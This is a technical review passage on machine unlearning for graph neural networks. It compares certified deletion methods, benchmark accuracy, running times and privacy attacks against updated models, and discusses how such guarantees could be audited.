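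The distance between the unlearned and retrained weights was almost useless for ranking methods. GIF, IDEA and MEGU (a method that fine-tunes the model) were all 1.27 from the retrained weights on Cora, and their distances were just as similar on the other five graphs. The original and retrained weights were probably that far apart before unlearning, and the updates moved the weights by much less.

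Jain and colleagues prove that if two networks have close weights, their activations are also close in every layer, up to a constant. Their proof bounds the effect of changing a layer's input but not its weights, so the constant must also account for the size of the incoming embeddings. In SGC, a node's score can't change by more than the weights do. Deep networks can make identical predictions even when their weights are far apart.

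The fidelity results lack two controls. One is the fidelity of the original model with no update. The other is the fidelity between two retraining runs that start from different random weights, since even those would disagree about some nodes. Without these controls, it is hard to know whether 92% on Cora is good.

Fidelity also depended on which nodes Jain and colleagues deleted. On Cora, IDEA's fidelity was 92% for random nodes, 89% for nodes with many links, and 88% for nodes from the second most common class. MEGU's was 96% for nodes with many links, slightly higher than for random ones. These differences are small, and the test kept the deleted nodes' edges, so they don't contradict the larger effect of degree that Chien and colleagues found.

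### The certified methods against their own references

Jain and colleagues left CGU and ScaleGUN out of the main comparison because both use one yes-or-no classifier per class and work only with linear GNNs. They test the two methods separately in an appendix and compare each with its own retrained reference, which avoids the mismatch in D'Angelo and colleagues' table.

| Graph | CGU retrained | CGU updated | CGU fidelity | ScaleGUN retrained | ScaleGUN updated | ScaleGUN fidelity |
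|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.6% | 87.4% | 99.0% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 92.6% |
| Citeseer | 75.9% | 75.1% | 97.1% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 93.8% |
| Photo | 62.2% | 62.2% | 99.8% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Amazon-Ratings | 34.7% | 35.2% | 96.3% | 31.7% | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Roman-Empire | 28.3% | 28.4% | 97.1% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 47.9% | 47.9% | 99.9% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 99.0% |

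When CGU is compared with a matched retrained model, its accuracy is within one percentage point on all six graphs, as the split of the test error predicts when the residual is small. The retrained model's own error varies far more. CGU scored 62% on Photo here and 92% in D'Angelo and colleagues' benchmark, so the choice of settings and data split changed accuracy by about 30 points, far more than the deletion did.

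ScaleGUN fails on Amazon-Ratings and Roman-Empire. Jain and colleagues connect this failure to the graphs' heterophily: linked nodes often have different labels. Heterophily lowers the accuracy of any model that averages over neighbours, but it should affect the retrained and updated models alike. CGU also stayed stable on both graphs.

On Amazon-Ratings, the logits of ScaleGUN's updated and retrained models were only 0.03 apart, the smallest distance in its results, yet the two models agreed on fewer than 6% of labels. That can happen if all five classes have nearly equal logits, so that a tiny shift changes which is highest. On Roman-Empire the distance was 0.54, so near-ties are a less plausible explanation there, and a fault in the setup is also possible.

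A certificate at ε = 1 would barely have excluded the result on Roman-Empire. If the retrained model's expected accuracy is 42.6%, the updated model's could fall as low as 15.7% under that certificate, and the measured value was 15.3%. An operator who cares about accuracy should therefore look at the residual and the margins between class scores rather than rely on ε.

### Deleting most of the training labels

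In another experiment on Cora, Jain and colleagues raised the share of deleted training nodes in steps to 80%. At 80%, the retrained GCN's accuracy fell below 20%, but the accuracy of MEGU, GIF and IDEA hardly changed. Their fidelity dropped and their logit distance rose. Jain and colleagues take this as a possible sign of unfaithful forgetting. If the remaining data cannot support an accuracy above 20%, a model that still scores over 80% must have kept what it learned from the deleted labels.

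However, there is reason to doubt the reference. In the original SGC experiments, Wu and colleagues reached about 81% on Cora from only 140 labelled papers. If the benchmark trains on 80% of Cora's papers, as is common in this field, about 430 labelled papers remain after the deletion, and retraining on those should do about as well. An accuracy below 20% is also worse than always guessing the most common subject, which covers about 30% of Cora.

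The weight distances also suggest that the retrained model is not a reliable reference. When the deletion grew from 10% to 80%, the distance to the retrained weights rose from 1.27 to about 682 for all three methods. The methods' updates cannot explain a jump that is nearly identical across all three, so the retrained weights must be very unusual, perhaps because training failed to converge. The three methods may well forget too little, since an approximation around the old weights gets worse as the deletion grows, but this experiment cannot show whether they do without a working reference.

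### Deletion capacity

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) analyzes theoretically how many records an operator can delete before test loss gets worse. It defines the deletion capacity of an (ε,δ)-certified method as the largest number of records the method can delete while keeping the excess risk below a chosen level. Excess risk is the model's expected loss on a new example minus the lowest expected loss that any weights could achieve.

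Sekhari and colleagues give a method for convex losses that can delete on the order of $n/d^{1/4}$ records from a model with $d$ weights trained on $n$ records. Differentially private training in general guarantees only about $n/d^{1/2}$.

The two methods tolerate different numbers of deletions because their noise has to mask effects of different sizes. After k of n training records are deleted, a Newton update leaves an error in the weights on the order of $(k/n)^2$, and each weight needs noise of that size. Over d weights, the noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{d}\,(k/n)^2$. Since the loss rises at most in proportion to the distance the weights move, the increase stays below a fixed level for k up to about $n/d^{1/4}$. A differentially private model is not updated after a deletion, so its noise has to mask the whole effect of the k records, which is on the order of $k/n$. The noise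 vector is then about $\sqrt{d}\,k/n$ long, which limits k to about $n/d^{1/2}$.

With Cora's 1,208 training nodes and 1,433 features, the two expressions come to 196 and 32. The formulas leave out constants that depend on ε, δ and the loss, so only the ratio of about six is meaningful, and the values themselves are not real capacities.

*Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* and *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) derive capacity guarantees for their own methods in the same framework. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that the measure ignores computation, so an operator could maximise it by retraining from scratch each time. The paper adds a computational deletion capacity, the number of records an operator can delete within a given time. This second measure ignores accuracy, so a model that doesn't depend on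 its training data would score best.

All of these results assume that the training records are independent draws from one distribution. That assumption fails on graphs, where neighbours' embeddings are averages over overlapping sets of people, so 1,000 linked nodes carry less information than 1,000 unrelated records. In the three-person example, all three embeddings are identical, so the second and third add labels but no new inputs.

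Deleting a well-connected person from a graph also changes the embeddings of unseen nodes nearby, so test accuracy can rise or fall even if the model's weights stay fixed. In Sekhari and colleagues' setting, by contrast, removing training records doesn't affect the new examples used to test the model.

The argument for $n/d^{1/4}$ also assumes that each record has a limited effect on the gradient. Without a graph, the gradient change Δ for one record has length at most 2. In the earlier example of a person with four neighbours, the limit was 470. If the rest of the argument stayed the same, the guaranteed capacity would shrink by a factor of 235, to less than one deletion for a graph the size of Cora.

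Some graph benchmarks would violate the assumption even if their nodes weren't linked. For example, the standard split of ogbn-arxiv divides papers by year, so the training and test papers come from different periods. Capacity theory is useful for comparing methods on unconnected records, but GNN operators can't use it to estimate how many deletions a model can take before its test accuracy falls too far.

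### Ridge regression as a reply

If a certificate requires a linear classifier anyway, the operator might as well choose one for which deletion is exact. Gaur and Sharma's ridge regression on SGC's embeddings needs no noise, and the updated model is identical to the retrained one, so it has the same test error. Squared loss may be a poor fit for class labels, so Gaur and Sharma compared their models with GCNs that had carefully tuned depth, normalisation and training schedules.

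| Graph | Exact model | Accuracy | Tuned GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Ridge | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| PubMed | Ridge | 80.7% | 81.2% |
| Photo | Ridge on expanded features | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | Ridge | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Roman-Empire | Layered ridge and kernel | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| ogbn-arxiv | Kernel | 71.9% | 73.6% |

On seven graphs where linked nodes tend to share a label, the exact models were on average only 0.45 points less accurate than the tuned GCNs. This is strong evidence against the objection that guarantees are available only for poor models. However, the ridge models get some help from Correct and Smooth, an optional step after training that spreads the known training errors and labels along the edges to adjust the predictions. After a deletion, the operator has to rerun this step on the reduced data, which takes little compute and keeps the result exact.

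Averaging alone is not enough for graphs such as Roman-Empire, so Gaur and Sharma use a layered model, LCF-Net, for them. Each layer averages the current representations over neighbours, fits a ridge regression to the labels, and appends the resulting class scores to every node's representation. A Gaussian kernel regression then makes the final prediction from a node's similarity to each training node. Although the model is nonlinear, it has an explicit solution, so solving again after a deletion gives exactly the retrained model.

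The fast local update no longer works for it, though, because a deletion changes the first layer's weights, which affect the class scores of every node. Everything from the second layer on then has to be solved again. The kernel step also depends on all pairs of training nodes, and its computation grows with the cube of their number. LCF-Net still trails the tuned GCN by 8 points on Roman-Empire and by 7 on Minesweeper, a synthetic graph based on the game. Gaur and Sharma attribute the gap to depth, because the tuned networks on these graphs have 9 to 15 layers and an ordinary two-layer network trails them by about as much.

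On ogbn-arxiv, the 71.9% accuracy comes from a kernel model with rescaled features and two rounds of feeding its own predictions back in. The fast local updates, which take about 2 milliseconds, come from plain ridge regression on SGC's embeddings. Gaur and Sharma give no accuracy for that model on this graph, so no single model has yet been shown to have both the accuracy and the speed.

Gaur and Sharma checked exactness in 109 combinations of dataset, model and request. In double precision, the weights matched those from retraining to within $10^{-15}$, and the predicted labels were the same in all but two cases, where a tie between classes resolved differently. In single precision on ogbn-arxiv, the weights differed by up to 0.001 because a graphics processor adds numbers in no fixed order. Two retraining runs would differ slightly for the same reason, so the difference probably reveals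 little about the deleted data.

The deletion is exact only for fixed settings. Gaur and Sharma choose the number of averaging steps, the penalty and the other settings by validation accuracy, and the deleted person's data influenced that choice. Certified methods have the same limitation. Even so, on graphs where neighbours tend to share labels, ridge regression seems a better starting point than a noisy logistic model with a residual budget.

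### Projector

Cong and Mahdavi (2023), in *Efficiently Forgetting What You Have Learned in Graph Representation Learning via Projection*, propose another method without noise, called Projector. In a linear GNN, the gradient of the loss is always a weighted sum of the current weights and the nodes' feature vectors. If training starts from zero, the weights therefore stay in the span of those vectors, the set of all their weighted sums. To delete a person, Projector moves the weights to the nearest point in the span of the remaining people's features:

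$$w_p = X_r^\top X_r\,(X_r^\top X_r)^{\dagger}\,w^*.$$

Here $X_r$ holds the remaining features and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which exists even for matrices with no ordinary inverse. The method avoids the neighbourhood term because it works on raw features, not embeddings. Cong and Mahdavi call the removal perfect because the new weights are a combination of only the remaining features.

The old weights may already be a linear combination of the remaining nodes' features, in which case the projection leaves them unchanged. In the example of three linked people with one feature each, any non-zero feature can be scaled to give any possible weight. After the deletion of node 1's feature, Projector would therefore keep the original weight of 0.528, along with everything the model learned from that person's feature and label, while retraining gives 0. On ogbn-arxiv, with 128 features and tens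 of thousands of remaining training nodes, the projection almost certainly changes nothing either.

Projector removes a direction from the model only if no remaining node's features contain it, as with a word that appears in just one deleted paper. Leaving such a direction in the model is a real form of leakage. Cong and Mahdavi's test, which injects features into the nodes due for deletion, seems well suited to detecting this leakage, but a method can pass such a test without producing a model close to a retrained one.

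This changes how to interpret Projector's results in Jain and colleagues' benchmark. Projector had the highest fidelity, between 98% and 100%, on a linear GNN that took over three hours to train on ogbn-arxiv. On that graph, the fidelity score probably compares a retrained linear model with one that never changed. If so, deleting 10% of the labels barely affects a linear model's predictions. CGU's fidelity of 96% to 99.9% would then also be weak evidence that its update does anything useful, although it is consistent with CGU's certificate.

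### Deletion requests designed to lower accuracy

All of these tests delete data that people contributed in good faith. *Attack by Unlearning* describes an attacker who adds nodes to a graph before training and later asks the operator to delete them. The model works normally until the deletion, when the error in the approximate update damages it.

In experiments on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Flickr, the added nodes made up 5% of the graph. Deleting them lowered a two-layer GCN's accuracy by 13 to 60 percentage points, depending on the graph and the update method. Deleting ordinary nodes lowered accuracy by less than 2 points with two of the three methods and by up to 6 with the third, gradient ascent, so testing only random deletions would not have revealed the larger drops.

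These experiments do not show that an attacker can defeat a valid certificate. They tested three methods, GIF, gradient ascent and CEU, and only CEU has a certificate. That certificate covers edge deletion under a convex loss, but the experiments tested node deletion on a network with a non-convex loss. The paper does not test CGU, ScaleGUN or IDEA.

For SGC, a correct residual check should prevent most of this damage. The retrained model never uses the attacker's nodes, and an update that passes the check can't be far from that model. The bound on the distance holds for every request, including one an attacker designs after seeing the model. A deletion that needs a large step would exceed the budget and force the operator to retrain, so the attacker could waste computing time but not ruin the predictions. Ridge regression would give the retrained model directly.

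## Running time and information leakage in independent tests

Developers of certified methods report updates that are a few times to a few hundred times faster than retraining. When others tested the same methods, the updates often took longer than retraining and did not consistently make attacks harder. Both findings depend heavily on how the testers set up the comparison.

### Deleting 5% of the edges

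D'Angelo and colleagues deleted 5% of the edges from five graphs and timed each certified method on SGC, in seconds.

| Graph | Retraining | CEU | CGU | ScaleGUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 18.4 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 51.8 |
| Photos | 19.7 | 22.9 | 316 | 3,096 |
| Computers | 35.5 | 69.6 | 247 | 162 |
| Flickr | 56.3 | 78.0 | 1,576 | 3,008 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 38.5 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 71.5 |

Retraining was faster than CEU, CGU and ScaleGUN in all fifteen comparisons. CEU took 1.2 to 2 times as long as retraining, CGU 1.5 to 28 times and ScaleGUN 1.9 to 157 times. IDEA was faster than retraining on four of the graphs but took 49.9 seconds on ogbn-arxiv. Fine-tuning on the remaining data, which has no certificate, took at most 18 seconds.

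Some of these times are hard to explain by the amount of work. ScaleGUN took 19 times as long on Photos as on Computers, which has twice as many edges and about the same number of features. CGU was quickest on DBLP, which has the most features and therefore the largest Hessian. The times could vary this much if the software split each deletion into many smaller requests and, on some graphs, had to retrain after most of them.

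The retraining times are also odd, because on four of the five graphs SGC took longer to retrain than a GCN, although SGC needs to average its features only once. The code probably repeated the averaging in every training pass. A more efficient version would make the certified methods look even slower by comparison. But training stopped early and left SGC with very low accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, so proper retraining might have taken longer. The exact ratios are therefore unreliable, but retraining is plausibly faster when an operator deletes this much data at once.

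### Why the developers' figures look so different

Much of the disagreement comes from how often the operator retrains. Chien and colleagues' fourfold speed-up on Cora compares an update after each request with retraining after each request. D'Angelo and colleagues retrained once for the whole 5%, or about 58,000 edges on ogbn-arxiv. Retraining after each edge would take 26 days at 38.5 seconds each. ScaleGUN would need about 15 hours at the 0.92 seconds per request that Yi and Wei measured on the same graph. Retraining once at the end takes less than a minute. A certified update can therefore save a lot of time if the operator must act on every request immediately, but probably not if the operator can collect requests for a week.

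D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the gap to request size, and say that certified methods are often tested on only tens of edges. Some tests were larger. CEU was tested on deletions of up to about 6% of the edges in CS, still with a reported speed-up of up to 5.2 times. That result was for deep networks, and the hardware and the number of conjugate gradient steps may also have differed. Yi and Wei deleted 5,000 edges at once, but these were only 0.0003% of the graph's 1.6 billion edges. Most of their speed-up came from faster propagation, which helps little on a graph where exact propagation is already quick.

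An earlier benchmark, *OpenGU* (Fan, Ai and colleagues, 2025), deleted 10% of the nodes and found that CGU ran out of time on ogbn-arxiv, CS and Flickr. D'Angelo and colleagues' run on ogbn-arxiv finished in a minute. Node deletions are harder than edge deletions, but a difference this large suggests that Fan, Ai and colleagues processed requests one at a time, while D'Angelo and colleagues processed them in batches.

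### Preprocessing and memory

Jain and colleagues point out that published running times usually leave out preprocessing, which involves building the reduced graph, finding the affected neighbours and collecting their gradients before updating the weights. The researchers include these steps in their own timings. Of the methods they timed, only IDEA has a claimed certificate, but that certificate does not cover the GCN they used.

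| Graph | Retraining (s) | IDEA (s) | IDEA without preprocessing (s) | Memory, retraining (MB) | Memory, IDEA (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 39 | 86 |
| Photo | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 151 | 543 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 1.70 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 147 | 551 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 9.90 | 5.31 | 1.71 | 1,290 | 8,264 |
| Reddit | 96.73 | Out of memory | – | 2,861 | Over 40 GB |

On Photo, the speed-up depends heavily on whether preprocessing is included. Without preprocessing on either side, retraining takes 0.50 seconds and IDEA takes 0.03, a speed-up of about 17 times. With preprocessing, the speed-up is 2.25 times. On Cora, IDEA saves about a quarter of a second, too little for an operator to notice.

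Reddit, with 233,000 nodes and 115 million edges, is the only graph in the benchmark where retraining takes more than ten seconds, and IDEA could not run on it. Retraining needed under 3 GB of memory, but IDEA exceeded the graphics card's 40 GB because it computes gradients and Hessian products for the whole graph at once. That computation could in principle be split into batches, but Jain and colleagues say this would reduce accuracy and speed, and that current code offers no stable way to do it. They did not time CGU or ScaleGUN.

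### Attacks on the updated models

The benchmarks measure leakage with several attacks:

- In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's predictions to guess whether a given node was in the training data.
- Link stealing relies on the tendency of linked nodes to receive similar predictions.
- LinkTeller measures how strongly one node's features influence the prediction for another.
- Unlearning inversion attempts to reconstruct deleted edges from the updated model's outputs.

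D'Angelo and colleagues measured how well the link stealing and LinkTeller attacks distinguish deleted edges from random pairs of nodes that were never linked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The link stealing scores on SGC were as follows.

| Graph | Original | Retrained | CGU | ScaleGUN | CEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 0.538 | 0.542 | 0.621 | 0.604 | 0.538 |
| Computers | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.514 | 0.542 |
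| DBLP | 0.600 | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| Flickr | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.902 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.533 |

D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that certificates do not reliably reduce an attacker's success. On Photos, CGU and ScaleGUN raised the score by 8.3 and 6.6 points over the original model. CGU lowered it on Flickr, but its accuracy there collapsed. On ogbn-arxiv, all three methods raised the LinkTeller score above the original model's 0.479. D'Angelo and colleagues interpret this as making the model more vulnerable than the original.

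Retraining also raised the LinkTeller score, to 0.520. CEU reached 0.512, ScaleGUN 0.534 and CGU 0.545, so all three ended up closer to the retrained model than the original model was, as a certified update should.

The link stealing scores on Photos are harder to interpret. CGU scores 7.9 points above the retrained model, but the mismatch in training pipelines that distorted the accuracy comparison also affects this one. CGU's classifier is more accurate, and a more accurate classifier may simply give more similar predictions to products that belong together.

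Jain and colleagues attacked IDEA but not CGU or ScaleGUN. IDEA's membership inference scores were close to 0.5, and its inversion scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.54 over six graphs. They also tested whether the updated model still confidently assigns deleted nodes to their original classes, and IDEA scored 0.50 on every graph. This last attack seems to have little power, because Projector also scored 0.50 on ogbn-arxiv, where it almost certainly left the weights unchanged.

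Fan and colleagues found that CGU fell short of the 0.5 target for membership inference on Citeseer, and treated this as incomplete unlearning despite the method's theory.

### Random guessing or the retrained model

Both 2026 benchmarks use 0.5 as the ideal attack score, whatever the retrained model scores. D'Angelo and colleagues defend this by separating two aims. An updated model should behave like a retrained one, and it should leak nothing about the deleted edges. The person who requested the deletion has good reason to care about the second aim. If two people delete their friendship from a social network and an outsider can still infer it, they gain little from knowing that the outsider could also infer it from a retrained model.

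But even the retrained model scores far from 0.5. On ogbn-arxiv, link stealing against a GCN scores 0.833 for both the original and the retrained model. The retrained model never used the deleted edges, so its score cannot come from memory of them. Papers that cite each other are more likely than random pairs to be about the same subject, so a good classifier tends to give them similar predictions whether or not it sees the citation.

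Much of the attack's success also depends on knowing the rest of the graph. When D'Angelo and colleagues tested link stealing against an unmodified GCN on Photos, the attack scored 0.518 with none of the remaining edges and 0.641 with a quarter of them.

Treating 0.5 as the target can also favor methods that damage the model. On Photos, the GCN updated with GNNDelete, an uncertified method, had the link stealing score closest to 0.5, at 0.530, but its accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 34.6%. Scores below 0.5 are misleading too, because an attacker can reverse every guess. For SGC on Flickr, LinkTeller scored 0.059 against the retrained model, which would become 0.941 with the guesses reversed.

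An attack score of 0.5 is the right target for testing whether a deleted link is still private. The retrained model is the right reference for judging a certificate, because the certificate guarantees only closeness to that model. D'Angelo and colleagues are right that certificates don't reliably lower attack scores, but retraining doesn't either, so that alone is no evidence that a certificate has failed.

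### What a certificate implies for an attack

D'Angelo and colleagues explain the results by saying that the guarantee limits the distance between weights, while the attacks exploit something else. This is true of a bound on distance alone, but the (ε,δ) definition covers every test on the weights. An attack is such a test because it computes its answer from the weights or from predictions made with them. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses the same argument, known as post-processing.

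The limits from the first section therefore apply. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, an attack that detects a deleted edge in 10% of retrained models can detect it in at most 27.2% of updated ones. This limit holds for any attack, however much computing power or outside knowledge the attacker has.

The argument also applies to AUC, which is a probability, and the inequalities limit the attack's failures as well as its successes. If retrained models have an average AUC of 0.833, a certificate with ε = 1 guarantees only that the average for updated models is between about 0.55 and 0.94, which is weak protection.

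The link stealing scores on SGC are consistent with ε = 1 on four of the five graphs. The exception is Flickr, where the retrained model scored 0.906. With ε = 1, updated models should then average at least about 0.74, but CGU scored 0.656 and ScaleGUN 0.638. Either these two methods did not meet ε = 1 for the whole model, which is harder when each class has a separate classifier, or the benchmark's retrained model is the wrong reference for them.

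The certificate's guarantee applies to each released model separately, so it does not cover Jain and colleagues' membership attack, which compares the predictions before and after the update.

### Edges that are easy to detect

Some edges are much easier to detect than others. D'Angelo and colleagues rank edges by a score called WalkCentrality, which measures how much other information flows past an edge during K rounds of propagation:

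$$\mathrm{WalkCentrality}(i,j)=\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big(\mathbf{1}^\top \hat{A}^t\big)_i\,\big(\hat{A}^{K-t-1}\mathbf{1}\big)_j.$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the symmetric averaging matrix. The first factor is the signal that reaches node i after t rounds, and the second is the signal that spreads from node j in the remaining rounds. For K = 2, the score is the sum of the entries of $\hat{A}$ in rows i and j.

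An edge between two nodes linked only to each other has a centrality score of 2, and each node has a weight of 0.5 in the other's sum. An edge between a hub with 100 neighbours and a neighbour with no other links has a score of about 7.6, and each node has a weight of 0.07 in the other's sum. Deleting a low-centrality edge therefore causes a large local change. In a GCN on Photos, deleting the 5% of edges with the lowest scores moved the endpoints' representations by a median of 0.309, compared with 0.060 for the 5% with the highest scores.

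LinkTeller's results show this difference. Its AUC on low-centrality edges was about 0.75 to 0.85 for every method on four of the five graphs. Its AUC on high-centrality edges ranged from 0.38 to 0.64. The low-centrality AUC was higher in all 138 paired comparisons, while accuracy barely differed. With SGC, the certified methods scored between 0.43 and 0.55 on high-centrality edges on every graph except Flickr.

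D'Angelo and colleagues found almost the same gap in scores after retraining a GCN, although they see the high scores on low-centrality edges as a weakness of existing unlearning methods.

| LinkTeller AUC | Low centrality | High centrality | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP, original | 0.748 | 0.454 | 0.679 |
| DBLP, retrained | 0.749 | 0.459 | 0.677 |
| ogbn-arxiv, original | 0.791 | 0.636 | 0.718 |
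| ogbn-arxiv, retrained | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.719 |

The realistic request is to delete edges within one research community on DBLP and the oldest citations on ogbn-arxiv. Since the retrained model never saw the deleted edges, the attack must be detecting something in the remaining graph. The endpoints of a deleted edge often still share a neighbour, through which one can influence the other, while most random pairs are too far apart to influence each other.

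No method that imitates retraining can remove this kind of leakage. Centrality may still affect how much of the residual budget a deletion uses, because a larger change in the embeddings tends to require a longer Newton step. Yi and Wei's worst-case bound is likewise largest for edges between poorly connected nodes.

### Scores calibrated against retraining

Several papers measure leakage relative to the retrained model. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing unlearning on images, reports the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' membership inference scores. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) averages the deviation from the retrained model over three accuracy measures and one attack score.

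For graphs, *CUNO* defines a calibrated score of $1 - |a - r|$, where $a$ and $r$ are the forgetting scores of the updated and retrained models under a membership attack. Forgetting too much lowers this score as much as forgetting too little. In its experiments, one uncertified method had a raw score of 0.69, against about 0.90 for retraining, so its calibrated score was 0.79. Gradient ascent had a higher raw score than retraining because it had damaged the classifier, and its calibrated score was 0.93. The certificate's two inequalities also limit differences in both directions, since a model that is unusually bad at recognising deleted data would be distinguishable from a retrained one.

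The same idea can be applied to D'Angelo and colleagues' SGC results by averaging each model's distance from the retrained model over the five graphs.

| Model | Link stealing | LinkTeller |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no update | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| CGU | 0.088 | 0.013 |
| ScaleGUN | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| CEU | 0.013 | 0.005 |

For LinkTeller, all three certified methods are closer to retraining than the original model is. For link stealing, the original model is as close to retraining as CEU and much closer than the other two. Link stealing hardly distinguishes a model that trained on these edges from one that did not, so differences between training pipelines dominate the comparison, and the result does not show that leaving the model alone is a good way to forget. A calibrated score is informative only if the original and retrained models clearly differ on the attack.

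*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) trains each attack on the retrained model, applies it to updated models, and finds that different attacks rank the same unlearning methods differently. As *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* notes, no collection of attacks can prove that nothing leaks.

### Testing the guarantee directly

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use attacks to test ε statistically. The auditor repeatedly trains a model on a random selection of candidate batches, has the algorithm unlearn that selection, and then guesses from the updated model which batches it contained. If the guesses are right more often than a given ε allows, the auditor can reject that ε, which gives a lower bound on the true value.

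Their tests on images and text included a Newton-style method whose certificate requires a convex loss. On an image network with a non-convex loss, the lower bound was 142.5, which means there was no meaningful guarantee. This supports the concern about using CEU or IDEA to certify a GCN, though the tests used a different network and method.

Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. For one certified method, the lower bound stayed near zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the target ε to 100,000. The audit was tighter for convex losses, but in two tests with a certified ε of 5, the best lower bounds were only 0.29 and 1.45. The audit also takes many runs of training and unlearning, typically 50 to calibrate the attack and 10 to 500 more to test it.

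### Why the weights alone prove nothing

An auditor needs to run the algorithm because a single set of weights is not enough to verify a certificate. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different datasets can produce the same weights. For example, a model that predicts the mean of its training data has a weight of 3 whether it was trained on 1, 2 and 6 or on 2 and 4. Someone who sees only the weight cannot tell whether the training data included the 6.

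Publishing a record of the training run does not prove that a person's data was removed from the model, because the operator could forge the record. Thudi and colleagues consider a log that lists the data and the weights at every step, so that a verifier can repeat each step. Training usually uses small batches of data, and different batches can change the weights in almost the same way. An operator could therefore replace every batch in the log that contains the deleted person's data with another that has nearly the same effect. The edited log would appear to show retraining without that person, although the operator never changed the model.

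Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness between weights cannot define unlearning, and that only the algorithm can be audited. This criticism applies only partly to the (ε,δ) definition, because it compares the probability distributions that two algorithms produce. But the user still receives only one set of weights, which is not enough to determine which distribution it was drawn from.

SGC with noise in the loss is a clear case, because every possible weight vector is the exact result of retraining with some noise vector. On Cora, at the default noise level, the noise vector typically has length 3.8. Suppose the operator ignores a request for a deletion that changes the gradient by a vector Δ of length 0.13. A verifier with the remaining data could compute the noise vector that would explain the old weights, but that vector would typically still have a length of about 3.8. Only a very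 large Δ would make the implied noise implausibly long.

Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but say the operator must also prove that it ran the certified algorithm. They suggest verifiable computation, in which a cryptographic proof accompanies the result. For SGC, the proof would have to cover the remaining graph, the random draw of the noise vector, each Newton update and the running total of residual bounds.

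*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes requiring a model's outputs to be statistically independent of the information to be forgotten, rather than comparing the model with a retrained one. Auditors can test this directly. On a graph, independence would be a much stricter requirement than matching a retrained model, because the remaining neighbours' data can reveal a good deal about the person whose data was removed.
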